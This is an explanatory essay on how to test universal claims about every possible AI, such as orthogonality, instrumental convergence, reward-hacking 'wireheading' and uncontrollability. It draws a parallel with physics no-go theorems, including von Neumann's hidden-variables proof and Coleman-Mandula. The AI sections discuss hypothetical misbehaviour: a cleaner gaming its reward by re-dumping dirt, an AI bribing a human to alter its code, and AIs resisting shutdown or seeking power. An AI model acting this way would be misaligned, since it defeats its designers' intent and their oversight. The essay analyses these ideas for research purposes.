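# How to check arguments about what every possible AI must do

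## What a claim about every possible AI says

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence often rest on universal claims, which cover every member of a class, such as every possible AI or every AI above some level of ability. Some of these claims are alarming. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that intelligent systems will behave harmfully unless they are carefully designed, because certain drives will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". Other universal claims are reassuring. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online catalogue of reasons for not worrying, includes the view that any sufficiently smart entity will recognise certain objective morals and adopt them, and the view that every superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) will have no goals of its own and never develop any.

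A true claim about every possible AI would be very useful, because nobody can yet test a superintelligence and the claim would hold for whichever design comes first. Physicists have long experience with similarly broad claims called no-go theorems, which prove that a goal cannot be reached under certain assumptions. Some of these theorems have held, but others failed to rule out what they seemed to rule out because they relied on an unstated assumption. Before looking for such an assumption in an argument about AI, a reader needs to know what the argument concludes, and the words "every", "AI" and "possible" can each be read in more than one way.

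### Agents, goals and rewards

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Its simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner detects which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. One policy for this cleaner is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

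If engineers trained the cleaner instead of writing its policy by hand, they would need a reward, the number a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Choosing a good reward is hard. Russell and Norvig imagine scoring the cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, and point out that it could get the top score by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. They prefer to give a point for each clean square at each moment.

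A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much an agent prefers it. Suppose the cleaner's utility is 10 for two clean squares, 6 for one and 0 for none. A gamble that leaves both squares clean half the time and neither clean the other half has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and a safe action that always leaves one clean has an expected utility of 6. An expected utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, so it takes the safe action. A utility function describes the preferences of the trained agent, not the reward used to train it. If clean floors and a high reading on the dirt counter always occurred together during training, the trained cleaner might prefer either.

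A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, in this case a clean floor. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else, as a charged battery helps with cleaning. The one-sentence policy contains no goals in any rich sense. It would suit an agent that valued clean floors and one that valued a full dust bag equally well, so it doesn't determine which goal the agent has. Many claims about what AIs will want assume that something inside the machine does determine this.

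Four claims about such agents recur in the debate. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines two of them. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have clean floors as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation.

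A more optimistic claim, self-limiting wireheading, is that a superintelligence would take control of its own reward signal, instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage, and leave the rest of the world alone. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reproduces the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach's joke that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem*, a later and more detailed treatment, gives the reasoning. An AI clever enough to kill everyone to make paperclips would find it easier to bribe a human to change its source code, or to aim gamma rays at its own memory until the counter reads its maximum. The last claim is uncontrollability, and Yampolskiy (2020) argued in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that humans cannot fully control advanced AI.

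### Four kinds of claim

Sentences about "what AI will do" come in at least four logical forms, and evidence that sinks one can leave another untouched.

| Kind of claim | Form | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal claim | Every AI does X | A derivation of X from something that no AI can lack | One AI that does not do X |
| Majority claim | Most AIs do X | A count, plus a rule for weighting the cases | A better rule that gives a different share |
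| Possibility claim | For any goal, there could be an AI that has it | A recipe that works whatever the goal | One goal that no AI could have |
| Forecast | AIs trained in present ways will probably do X | Tests of trained systems, and an account of why training leads to X | Trained systems that mostly do not do X |

A single capable AI that does not resist being switched off would disprove the claim that every capable AI will resist. It could still be true that most capable AIs would resist, and the example would be only weak evidence against a forecast that next year's models will probably resist. People often cite a few badly behaved models as support for a claim about all AIs, but these models at best support a forecast. A claim about "most" possible AIs means nothing over an unlimited range of possible goals until someone decides how much weight each goal gets.

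The orthogonality thesis is a possibility claim, roughly that for every goal there is some possible AI that has it. Its denial is that there is some goal every possible AI lacks, which is a universal claim about AIs. Anyone who holds that no highly intelligent machine could care only about clean floors has therefore taken on the heavier burden of proof, often without noticing. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis* is explicit that the thesis requires only at least one suitable agent among all designs, so a particular architecture that can accept only some goals is no objection to it. A single odd exception would not do much harm either, because the thesis covers only "more or less" any goal. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, excludes goals that are unfeasibly complex and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. The second exclusion is needed because,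 in Bostrom's example, a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long.

Real claims often mix the forms. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Gyges quotes and criticises in *Counting Arguments and AI*, contains the claim that a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. The claim is limited to certain methods but covers every superintelligence made with them. A safe superintelligence would count against it only if it were made with methods like current ones.

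The scope of a claim can also change within a single work. Bostrom introduces instrumental convergence as covering "almost any intelligent agent", but his formal statement covers only "many intelligent agents". Omohundro writes of "any design", but he defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This exception is sensible, but it can make the claim very hard to refute. If an advanced AI lacks the drives, a defender can always reply that its designers must have counteracted them. Testing the claim requires a way to tell whether the designers did so without relying on whether the AI has the drives.

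Yampolskiy's argument is about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, though his headline is less specific. He grants that a simple tic-tac-toe program is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". But his claim is still universal in that it covers every method of control anyone might devise. He quotes a warning about universal claims from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk: "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier."

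### Four senses of "possible"

An AI is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is buildable in practice if people have, or could get, the method and resources to make it. The strictest condition is that someone is likely to build it. An AI that meets any of these four conditions also meets the ones before it, but may not meet the ones after it.

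Cases that pass one test and fail the next are easy to find. No agent could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, an example from Arbital, because that is logically impossible. A table listing the right move for every possible history of a chess game involves no contradiction, but Alex's Notes, a reader's summary of Russell and Norvig, puts its size at 10¹⁵⁰ entries, compared with fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms in the known universe. Yampolskiy (2014) argued that anyone who accepts materialism must also accept that accurate software simulations of human minds are possible, but nobody knows how to make one. Any competent programmer could write a chess engine designed to lose, but there is little demand for one.

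Bostrom intends his thesis in the weakest sense, that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible. He notes that this does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal." How confident one should be depends heavily on which sense is meant. Some readers of Arbital's entry put 99% on orthogonality, and a commenter wrote that this figure looked "clearly crazy" if "can exist" meant physically possible, at high efficiency and with limited resources. The entry also gives a version about what people can build, namely that at least one humanly feasible way of developing advanced agents leaves the choice of goal free. People who want to know whether a safe AI is achievable need that version, which requires much more evidence.

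The same problem arises with the word "impossible". In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky recalls noticing that it could mean either a mathematical proof from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that", and admits that he had always used it in the second sense.

Widening the class from AIs that people can build to AIs that logic allows also makes every universal claim harder to defend and every possibility claim easier. So a person who argues for a possibility claim over the wide class and then applies it to next year's products hasn't shown that it holds for those products. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (2016), Anton Geraschenko complained of a similar switch. He worried that orthogonality is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they use it.

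### The argument from the space of minds

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* makes the best-known general case against universal claims about AI. He considers "What will AIs do?" a trick question because it treats AIs as a natural class. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, but two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He pictures all human minds as a tiny dot inside a much larger sphere of possible minds.

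Yudkowsky considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. A string of a trillion bits has two to the trillionth power possible values, a number with about 300 billion digits. That is how many chances there are for a claim that all minds do X to be false, or for a claim that at least one mind does X to be true. He concludes that one should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do. He thinks people make such claims anyway because they imagine themselves in the machine's place and report what they would do.

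Arbital's entry on orthogonality makes the same argument with a million bits, and Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes it with a billion yes-or-no design choices. The argument works just as well with these smaller numbers, which suggests that its strength comes from the variety among minds rather than how many there are.

A large number of possible minds does not by itself show that some mind lacks a given property. Suppose each of N minds had an independent chance p of lacking it. The chance that at least one of them lacked it would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With N as large as Yudkowsky's, this is practically 1 unless p is extremely small. But if the property follows from the definition of a mind, or from logic, then p is exactly 0 and so is the result, for any N. Geraschenko, who called mind design space "vast, but not arbitrary", made the same point with integers. There are infinitely many,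 but nobody should infer that one must have two different prime factorisations "because there are so many integers", since a theorem rules it out.

He pressed the objection with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The size of the space of possible minds equally supports the existence of powerful minds with such preferences and powerful minds devoted to paperclips, yet advocates of orthogonality usually deny that the first kind can exist. Yudkowsky conceded most of this in reply. He wrote that if the size argument were the only argument for orthogonality, it would prove much too much. He still used it to correct people who begin by wondering what this strange new species will want, but he based orthogonality on other arguments. He had also included the needed qualification in his original essay, where he claimed only that there is a mind with almost any "logically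 consistent" property.

Most strings of a trillion bits are not minds. Yampolskiy's 2014 definition counts only programs that exhibit intelligence, and a claim about superintelligence covers only a small part of those. Each restriction may exclude designs with some properties more often than others. If the designs that lack some property also fail at hard tasks, a universal claim about highly capable minds could be true even though the same claim about all minds has many counterexamples. The actual disagreement is about whether highly capable minds can have certain goals or habits, and counting strings cannot settle it.

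Yudkowsky's companion essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, gives a better argument than counting possible minds. He imagines a mind that has just accepted some argument, with its assent marked by a transistor putting out +3 volts. A near-copy of that mind has a trapdoor under the transistor, and a little gray man climbs out at the right moment and sets the output to −3 volts, so the near-copy does not assent. The same change could be made for any argument, so no argument must persuade every physically possible mind. This reasoning is less decisive against claims about only those minds above some level of ability. A single trapdoor barely impairs a mind, but a mind blocked from assenting to arithmetic wherever it came up would be a very poor engineer.

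The size of the space of possible minds also does not show which minds people will build. Gyges compares the misuse of it to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found working proteins because they are a vanishing fraction of possible proteins. Both arguments wrongly assume a random draw. Engineers start from data that people produced and from existing systems, which they change step by step. The nearest thing to a random draw is a large untrained network with random settings, which outputs noise or nothing. This is a good objection to anyone who turns the number of possible minds into a probability of disaster. It does not weaken the advice against generalising over all minds, and it does not show that the minds within reach are safe, as Gyges accepts.

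### Three awkward cases

It can be unclear whether a definition of "AI" covers a program that ignores its inputs. For example, a vacuum cleaner that moves right at every step, whatever its sensors register, reaches square B and stays there. Russell and Norvig's broad definition still allows us to view it as an agent, though they intend the word as a tool for analysis and remark that one could even view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4". The cleaner doesn't seek power or hack its reward, and its owner can predict everything it will do. If it counts as an AI, it is a trivial counterexample to both "every AI seeks power" and "every AI hacks its reward".

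People who make claims about every possible AI mean capable AIs, so they have to specify how capable, without mentioning the behaviour in dispute. If "advanced" partly means "good at gathering resources for its ends and inclined to do so", the claim that advanced AIs gather resources is true by definition and can't be used to predict what any machine will do. Yudkowsky had met people who made the same move by declaring that anything that failed to behave as they expected was "by definition" not a mind.

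Even a threshold based on results can admit a program that ignores its inputs. Russell and Norvig observe that an agent with complete advance knowledge of its environment doesn't need to perceive anything. A fixed list of moves could clean one particular floor perfectly and pass a test there, but it would fail a test over many unfamiliar floors.

The giant lookup table is harder to dismiss, because it can be as capable as one likes. A table that lists an action for each possible history of perceptions can exactly reproduce any policy over a finite lifetime, including the best possible policy for keeping floors clean or counting grains of sand. Something close to the orthogonality thesis is therefore almost trivially true of behaviour, if "possible" means logically possible. But the table would be too large to exist in any universe like ours. The two-square cleaner can receive four different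 perceptions at each step, so over a lifetime of 1,000 steps its table needs 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁰², far more than the table for chess. The table therefore refutes universal claims about the behaviour of all logically possible AIs, but not claims about AIs that could be built. It is also unclear whether the table has a final goal. An observer can describe it as pursuing clean floors, but nothing in it represents a clean floor or works out how to get one. A claim about what every AI wants needs a definition of wanting that settles whether the table wants anything.

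"No AI can outrun light" is true of every possible AI. It holds for the cleaner that only moves right, any table small enough to exist and every superintelligence, and having two to the trillionth power possible designs doesn't make an exception any more likely. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) lists other limits that would bind any superintelligence. It could not prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics. Nielsen is less sure about two more limits. He says a superintelligence probably could not solve the halting problem, which asks for a method of telling whether any given program will ever stop, or quickly solve the hardest of the puzzles whose answers are easy to check. He is right to be more cautious about these, because Turing's theorem rules out solving the halting problem only for ordinary computers, so a machine of some other kind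 might escape it, and the limit on puzzles rests on an unproved conjecture.

None of these limits depends on what the AI wants or how it works. The speed limit holds for AIs because it holds for anything made of matter, and it is exactly as secure as the physics behind it. A proof that every advanced AI seeks power, or that every one would settle for manipulating its own reward counter, would need a premise that is true of minds of every possible design. Physicists have sometimes been sure they had a premise that was true of all matter, and been wrong.

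## Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

The best-known example is a proof about chance in quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles. The theory usually gives only the probability of each result of a measurement. Two particles prepared in exactly the same way can give different results, and nothing in the theory accounts for the difference. In older physics, probabilities came from ignorance. Someone who knows only the temperature of a gas can describe the speeds of its molecules only statistically, even though each molecule has a definite speed. Hidden variables would play the part of those speeds in quantum mechanics. They would be further facts about each particle that, together with its quantum state, settled the result of every measurement in advance. Einstein believed that the quantum description was incomplete in roughly this way.

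In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof, in *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, that many physicists took to rule out hidden variables. Twenty years later the physicist David Bohm produced a hidden-variable theory with the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. Von Neumann's mathematics was correct, but his proof relied on a premise that is true of quantum mechanics and need not be true of a theory underlying it.

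### The premise about averages

In von Neumann's proof, an average is the mean result of measuring one quantity on a large group of particles prepared alike. If hidden variables exist, a physicist could in principle sort the group into subgroups whose particles share the same hidden values. Within a subgroup, every measurement of a given quantity would give the same result. Physicists call such a subgroup dispersion-free because its results have no spread. Von Neumann set out to show that no dispersion-free group can exist.

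Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, separate his argument into four assumptions. One is that every physical quantity has an average in every group, and that a quantity which cannot be negative has an average that is not negative either. Two more connect physical quantities with Hermitian operators, the mathematical objects that represent them in quantum mechanics. Each quantity has its own operator, and the sum of two quantities has the sum of their operators. The remaining assumption is additivity, that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages:

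Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S)

Von Neumann required this even of quantities that nobody can measure together.

Von Neumann used the four assumptions to derive a single formula for the averages in any group. The effect is easiest to see with spin, a property that makes particles such as electrons behave like tiny magnets. To measure spin along some direction, a physicist turns a large magnet that way and sends the particle past it, and the particle swerves to one side or the other. In suitable units the result is always +1 or −1. The formula implies that every group has some direction along which its average spin is 0. Half the results along that direction must then be +1 and half −1, so they vary. In more complicated systems too, every group that obeys the formula has some quantity whose results vary. So no group is dispersion-free, and hidden variables seem impossible.

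Additivity is trivial when an experiment can measure both quantities on the same particle, because the value of the sum is then the two values added together, so the averages add too. But measuring spin along a direction x and spin along a perpendicular direction y requires magnets in different positions, and no experiment measures both at once. Measuring their sum requires a third magnet position.

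### Bell's counterexample

The physicist John Bell showed that hidden variables cannot satisfy additivity in this case. In quantum mechanics, the sum of the spins along x and y is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them. Measuring spin along any direction gives +1 or −1, so the sum can only be +√2 or −√2. If each particle had definite spins along x and y, adding them would give 2, 0 or −2. In a dispersion-free group, the average of a quantity is the value that every member has, so additivity would require √2 or −√2 to equal 2, 0 or −2, which is impossible.

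Quantum averages do satisfy this assumption, which is why it seemed so reasonable. Suppose a physicist prepares many particles with spin +1 along x. Their average along x is 1. Along y, half give +1 and half give −1, so the average is 0. Quantum mechanics predicts that measuring the sum of the x and y spins will give +1.41 for 85.4% of the particles and −1.41 for the other 14.6%. The average is then 1.41 × (0.854 − 0.146) = 1, which equals the sum of the separate averages, 1 + 0.

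Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, gave a small model that shows how averages can add up when the values beneath them do not. Each particle carries a hidden number λ, spread evenly between −½ and ½, and a simple rule turns λ and the position of the magnet into a definite result. For the particles just described, the rule gives these results:

| Hidden number λ | Share of particles | Spin along x | Spin along y | Sum, measured with a diagonal magnet | Spins along x and y, added |
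|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to −0.354 | 14.6% | +1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| −0.354 to 0 | 35.4% | +1 | −1 | +1.41 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 50% | +1 | +1 | +1.41 | 2 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ in every row, but their averages are the same. Someone who knew λ could predict each result with certainty, while someone who didn't would see exactly the statistics of quantum mechanics. Bell attached no physical meaning to λ and offered the model only to show that von Neumann had not ruled out such models. Hidden states have to reproduce the quantum averages when mixed together, but there is no reason each state should obey every rule that the averages obey.

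This is an unusual kind of hidden premise, an unstated assumption that an argument needs. Von Neumann stated additivity, but he did not point out that applying it to the hypothetical subgroups was a separate step, or justify that step.

### How Bohm got past the proof

Bohm's theory of 1952 covers all of quantum mechanics for particles moving much slower than light, not just a single spin. It developed an idea that Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1927. Bell (1982), in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave*, explains that in this theory each particle always has a definite position, and the wave of ordinary quantum mechanics is a real field that guides its motion. Chance enters only in the particles' starting positions, and everything after that is deterministic. If the starting positions follow the usual quantum probabilities, one can prove that the later positions will too. Since the result of any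 experiment is ultimately the position of something, such as a pointer on a dial, the theory also reproduces the other quantum statistics.

In a spin experiment, the magnet splits the wave into two packets that move apart, and the particle ends up in one of them depending on where it began. The particle had no spin value before the measurement. A magnet in another position splits the wave differently and may send the same particle the other way, so the results from three magnet positions need not add up. Similarly, a Bohmian particle in a closed box can be at rest even when ordinary quantum mechanics gives it a high energy. Measuring its momentum changes the wave and sets the particle moving, and the result is the momentum it gained during the measurement.

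Bohm's theory avoided the proof, but his explanation of how it did so was not quite right. *Historical Debates over the Physical Reality of the Wave Function* (2026) quotes an October 1951 letter to the physicist Wolfgang Pauli in which Bohm wrote that von Neumann had put hidden variables only in the particle, whereas his own theory also had them in the measuring apparatus. Bell pointed out that his own small model works with hidden variables in the particle alone. And if one grants additivity, moving the hidden variables somewhere else does not avoid the proof.

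His theory counts against von Neumann's argument in two ways. First, it is an escape from the theorem, meaning that it reaches the supposedly impossible result by breaking one of the assumptions, which leaves the theorem true. Second, it is a countermodel to a looser argument that many people drew from the theorem, which runs from "the predictions of quantum mechanics are correct" to "there are no hidden variables". The premise holds in his theory but the conclusion fails, so the looser argument is invalid and needs a further premise.

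Many physicists disliked Bohm's theory. Einstein found it "too cheap", and Pauli and Werner Heisenberg objected that measurements reveal a particle's real position but not its real momentum. These may be good reasons not to believe the theory, but the impossibility claim still fails, because a countermodel only has to be consistent and fit the premises. Von Neumann himself apparently accepted that the theory met this standard. Bohm reported hearing that von Neumann thought the work correct and "even elegant", but expected trouble extending it to spin.

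### Thirty years of reception

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, published the same objection in 1935, long before Bell's paper. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls" with additivity, and she agreed that additivity holds for any group of particles that share a quantum state, because the quantum formula for averages guarantees it. But if someone discovered a new feature and used it to pick out part of the group, the formula had not been shown to apply to that part. Hermann concluded that the proof was circular, because applying the formula there assumes that no new feature could affect the results, which is what von Neumann was supposed to prove.

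Hardly anyone noticed Hermann's objection. Del Santo (2026), in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944-45 debate*, repeats the suggestion that this was partly because she was "young, a woman and an outsider". Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, gives other reasons. Her essay appeared in a little-known series devoted to a school of Kantian philosophy. Her summary for a leading science journal left von Neumann out and argued that nobody needed hidden variables anyway. Both explanations could be true, and neither implies that physicists had an answer to her objection. She had sent an earlier version of the essay to several physicists in 1933. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, replying on behalf of Niels Bohr, conceded at once that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic extension of quantum mechanics. He thought physical arguments made one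 very unlikely, and Hermann came to agree after long discussions with Heisenberg.

The concession stayed in private letters, while others kept citing the proof in public. Del Santo reports that Whittaker and Bose both appealed to it in a debate over determinism in 1944 and 1945, arguing that hidden variables were fundamentally impossible. Even after Bohm's theory, Jauch and Piron (1963), in *Can Hidden Variables be Excluded in Quantum Mechanics?*, described von Neumann's result as an "early and rather decisive answer" and saw no more chance for hidden variables than there had been thirty years before.

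Yet in the same paper they concede that additivity is difficult to justify for quantities that nobody can measure together, and they offer a stronger proof without it. They assume instead that if measurements of *a* and *b* are each certain to give "yes", then "*a* and *b*" is also certain, which sounds like plain logic. If *a* is "spin up along one direction" and *b* is "spin up along another", a particle with hidden variables could have both properties. But in quantum mechanics no state makes both certain, and the formal counterpart of "*a* and *b*" is always false. Under the new assumption, hidden variables therefore lead directly to a contradiction. Bell objected, as before, that "and" here links experiments with two different magnets, and that only the averages have to obey the quantum rule for "and".

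Bell then examined the most careful version he could construct, which assumes additivity only for quantities that can be measured together. It still seemed to rule out hidden variables for anything more complicated than a single spin. But he found another unstated assumption, that measuring a quantity gives the same result whatever else is measured with it. Bohm's theory violates this assumption too, so fixing the proof's known weakness had not been enough to rule out hidden variables.

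Bell had finished his paper by August 1964, but it did not appear until 1966. His view then became standard, and others often stated it harshly. In *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, Mermin (1993) called von Neumann's assumption "silly" and wondered whether those who appealed to the proof had ever studied it.

### The dispute over what von Neumann meant

Some philosophers of physics think this verdict is unfair. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, and Dieks argue that additivity was a definition. If nobody can measure two quantities together, it is unclear what their "sum" is. On their reading, von Neumann defined the sum as the quantity whose average, in every group, equals the two quantities' averages added together. Additivity cannot be the mistake, then, because a definition cannot be false.

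They also show that von Neumann understood the problem with sums. His example was the energy of an electron in an atom. This energy has one part that depends on momentum and another that depends on position, but physicists find it from the frequency of the light the atom emits, not by measuring the two parts and adding them. He was also more cautious than his reputation suggests. He allowed that quantum mechanics might be false, though he thought this improbable, and he called it an exaggeration to say that causality was finished. Bub and Dieks read him as proving that a hidden-variable theory cannot both treat the measured quantities as properties particles already have and keep the quantum link between quantities and operators. Bohm's theory gives up that link, so it supports his conclusion.

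Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann's assumptions already defined the sum another way, as the quantity whose operator is the sum of the two operators. He used this definition in his derivation and then applied additivity to the result. If operators define the sum, additivity is a substantive claim that can fail. He blamed the assumptions about operators for the clash with hidden variables and never considered giving up additivity within the subgroups, which would have left ordinary quantum mechanics unchanged.

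Bell's small model fits both descriptions. Bub and Dieks's sum is in the last column of the table, where the two spins add up by definition but no magnet measures the total. Mermin and Schack's sum is in the column beside it, where a diagonal magnet measures the sum but additivity fails in every row. The theorem shows only that a hidden-variable theory must give up something on von Neumann's list, and which item it gives up depends on how one defines a sum.

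Scholars still dispute how much von Neumann claimed. He wrote that the question was not one of interpretation, because quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a non-statistical account to be possible. Bell's model and Bohm's theory prove him wrong if he meant that its predictions would have to fail, but he was right if he meant only that the link between quantities and operators would have to fail. Bub and Dieks can point to a nearby sentence in which he says that the assumptions about operators would fail. But just before it, in the English translation, he says that hidden variables can never re-derive "the established results of quantum mechanics", and Bohm later re-derived them. The defence shows that he hedged, but he still claimed too much in places. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) similarly concludes that the result is correct and not circular, but that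 von Neumann read too much into it. *Hidden Variables* (2024) suggests instead that the trouble may have begun with a mistranslation of the German word *prüfen*, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Hermann read the book in German.

### The theorem and what people concluded from it

Von Neumann proved that no group of particles can satisfy all four assumptions and also be dispersion-free. Few people repeated the theorem in that form. Bell, who could not read German as a student, learned of it from a book by Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. Born wrote that von Neumann had started from a few "very plausible" postulates about averages and had shown that "no concealed parameters can be introduced". Born did not say which postulates, so his readers could not check whether hidden variables had to obey them. Bell set the question aside until 1952, when he "saw the impossible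 done". A theorem about AI can lose its conditions in the same way, when people report a result about agents with certain mathematical properties to the public as a statement about every AI.

Critics can be just as careless with each other's conclusions. Dieks opens *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* with the familiar story that Bell exposed an obvious blunder, in order to reject it. *Provability of Consistency* (2026), a paper on mathematical logic, quotes those opening lines as Dieks's own account. In *No-Go Theorems*, Dardashti (2021) uses the long series of reversals over this proof to illustrate how hard such results are to interpret.

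Bell thought that serious people had accepted arbitrary assumptions because of the word "measurement". The word suggests that an instrument reveals the value of an existing property, and such values ought to add up. In Bohm's theory, and in Bohr's very different view of quantum mechanics, the particle and the apparatus together produce the result. Bell wanted physicists to say "experiment" instead. He also recommended testing general reasoning against simple models, and a model of a single spin was enough to expose the problem in von Neumann's proof.

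Bell ended the 1982 paper by hoping that de Broglie would go on inspiring people who suspect that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination". This is too strong as a general rule, and Bell did not quite believe it himself. He made an exception for proofs about local causality, roughly the principle that an event cannot instantly affect something far away. His own more famous theorem of 1964 is one of these, and Bohm's theory is not a counterexample to it, because distant particles affect one another in that theory. He still hoped that "some simple constructive model" would one day illuminate these proofs too, "perhaps harshly".

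## Other physics theorems and the assumptions that let people escape them

Von Neumann's proof failed to exclude hidden variables because of a physical assumption about averages. Physicists have escaped other no-go theorems by changing other parts of the argument. Dardashti divides such a theorem into a goal, the physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them and the framework of the proof, such as a particular theory. The proof shows that these are incompatible, but not which one to give up. Physicists escaped the Coleman-Mandula theorem by changing the mathematics and the Nielsen-Ninomiya theorem by adding a dimension of space. With time crystals, they changed the goal. Each change had a drawback, and in each case physicists still could not achieve some of what the theorem ruled out.

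### Changing the mathematics: the Coleman-Mandula theorem

A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. Experiments in a closed laboratory give the same results if someone moves the laboratory a mile east, turns it round, sets it in steady motion or waits until tomorrow. These are spacetime symmetries, and together they form the Poincaré group. An internal symmetry changes particles from one kind to another without moving them. The strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, acts the same way on protons and neutrons, so turning every proton into a neutron and every neutron into a proton would not affect this force.

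In the 1960s many physicists hoped to join the two kinds of symmetry in one larger group. It is always possible to do this trivially, by putting both in one group where neither affects the other. Moving a particle and then changing its type gives the same result as changing its type and then moving it. But a trivial combination explains nothing new. One hope, as Dardashti recounts, was to explain why neutrons are slightly heavier than protons. A particle's mass is linked to the symmetries of spacetime, and if these are independent of the proton-neutron symmetry, the two masses have to be equal. If the order of the operations mattered, the masses could instead obey a formula such as

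m²(proton) = m²(neutron) − c²

with c chosen to fit the measured difference. Another hope was to put particles with different spins into one family. A scheme called SU(6) did this for slow particles, but attempts to make it fit with relativity failed.

In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that only the trivial combination was possible. Their theorem is about the S-matrix, which gives the probability of each outcome when particles collide. It has five stated conditions, given here in simplified form:

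1. The symmetries of the S-matrix include the Poincaré group.
2. All particles have positive energy, and only a finite number of particle types have masses below any given value.
3. The numbers that describe how two particles bounce off each other vary smoothly with energy and angle.
4. At almost every energy, any two particles affect each other when they meet.
5. The symmetry operations act on the particles' momenta in a mathematically well-behaved way.

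A rough argument shows why the theorem is plausible. When two particles collide, conservation of energy and momentum determines almost everything except the angle at which they fly apart. Any further spacetime symmetry would add another conservation law and restrict that angle to a few values, so scattering could not vary smoothly with angle.

Coleman and Mandula acknowledged the weak points they saw. They called the fifth condition "both technical and ugly" and hoped that better mathematicians would remove it. But physicists later escaped the theorem by dropping an assumption that Coleman and Mandula had not listed, that symmetries form a Lie algebra, the standard mathematics for continuous symmetries. The elements of a Lie algebra, called generators, are very small transformations, such as a tiny turn about some axis. To compare two generators A and B, one applies them in both orders and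 subtracts the results, which gives AB − BA. For tiny turns about two different axes, this is a tiny turn about a third. In a Lie algebra, AB − BA must always be built from generators already in the algebra.

A graded Lie algebra also has generators called odd, and for a pair of these the rule uses the sum AB + BA instead of the difference. In supersymmetry, the odd generators convert between fermions (the class of particles that includes electrons) and bosons (the class that includes particles of light). Applying two of them in both orders and adding the results can give a shift in space and time. This connects changing a particle's type to moving it, which the theorem had seemed to forbid.

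Three pairs of physicists discovered supersymmetry while working on other problems, not by looking for a gap in the Coleman-Mandula theorem. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman, in Moscow in 1971, were looking for a higher symmetry that might explain why only some of the interactions that relativity allows occur in nature. Dmitry Volkov and Vladimir Akulov wanted to describe the neutrino, which physicists then thought had no mass. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino were extending a two-dimensional idea from string theory to four dimensions. According to Dardashti, none of their first papers cited Coleman and Mandula. Wess and Zumino said in a footnote to a later paper that they had apparently evaded the theorem because "their algebra is not an ordinary Lie algebra". Mathematicians had introduced graded algebras, the kind supersymmetry uses, in the 1950s, well before the theorem, so a systematic search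 for alternatives could have found them.

The missing premise is easy to misdescribe, even in hindsight. Coleman and Mandula assumed a restriction on the algebra, and they needed a good deal of physics to get from it to their conclusion that internal symmetries combine trivially with spacetime symmetries. *A New Insight on Physical Phenomenology* (2020) identifies that conclusion as the missing premise, which would make their proof circular.

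Graded algebras turned out to allow only a limited escape. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius worked out which symmetries such algebras permit. The ordinary generators in a graded algebra form a Lie algebra by themselves, so the old theorem applies to them directly, as *Generalization of the Coleman-Mandula Theorem to Higher Dimension* points out. Every ordinary generator outside the Poincaré group still has to be internal. The only additions are the odd generators, and the new theorem severely restricts these too. *A Collection of Exercises in Two-Dimensional Physics, Part 1* describes the result as exactly analogous to the original, with an enlarged "super-Poincaré" group in place of the Poincaré group. This limit also depends on a choice of algebra, and *Novel possible symmetries of S-matrix generated by ℤ₂ⁿ-graded Lie superalgebras* (2025) explores still more general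 algebras.

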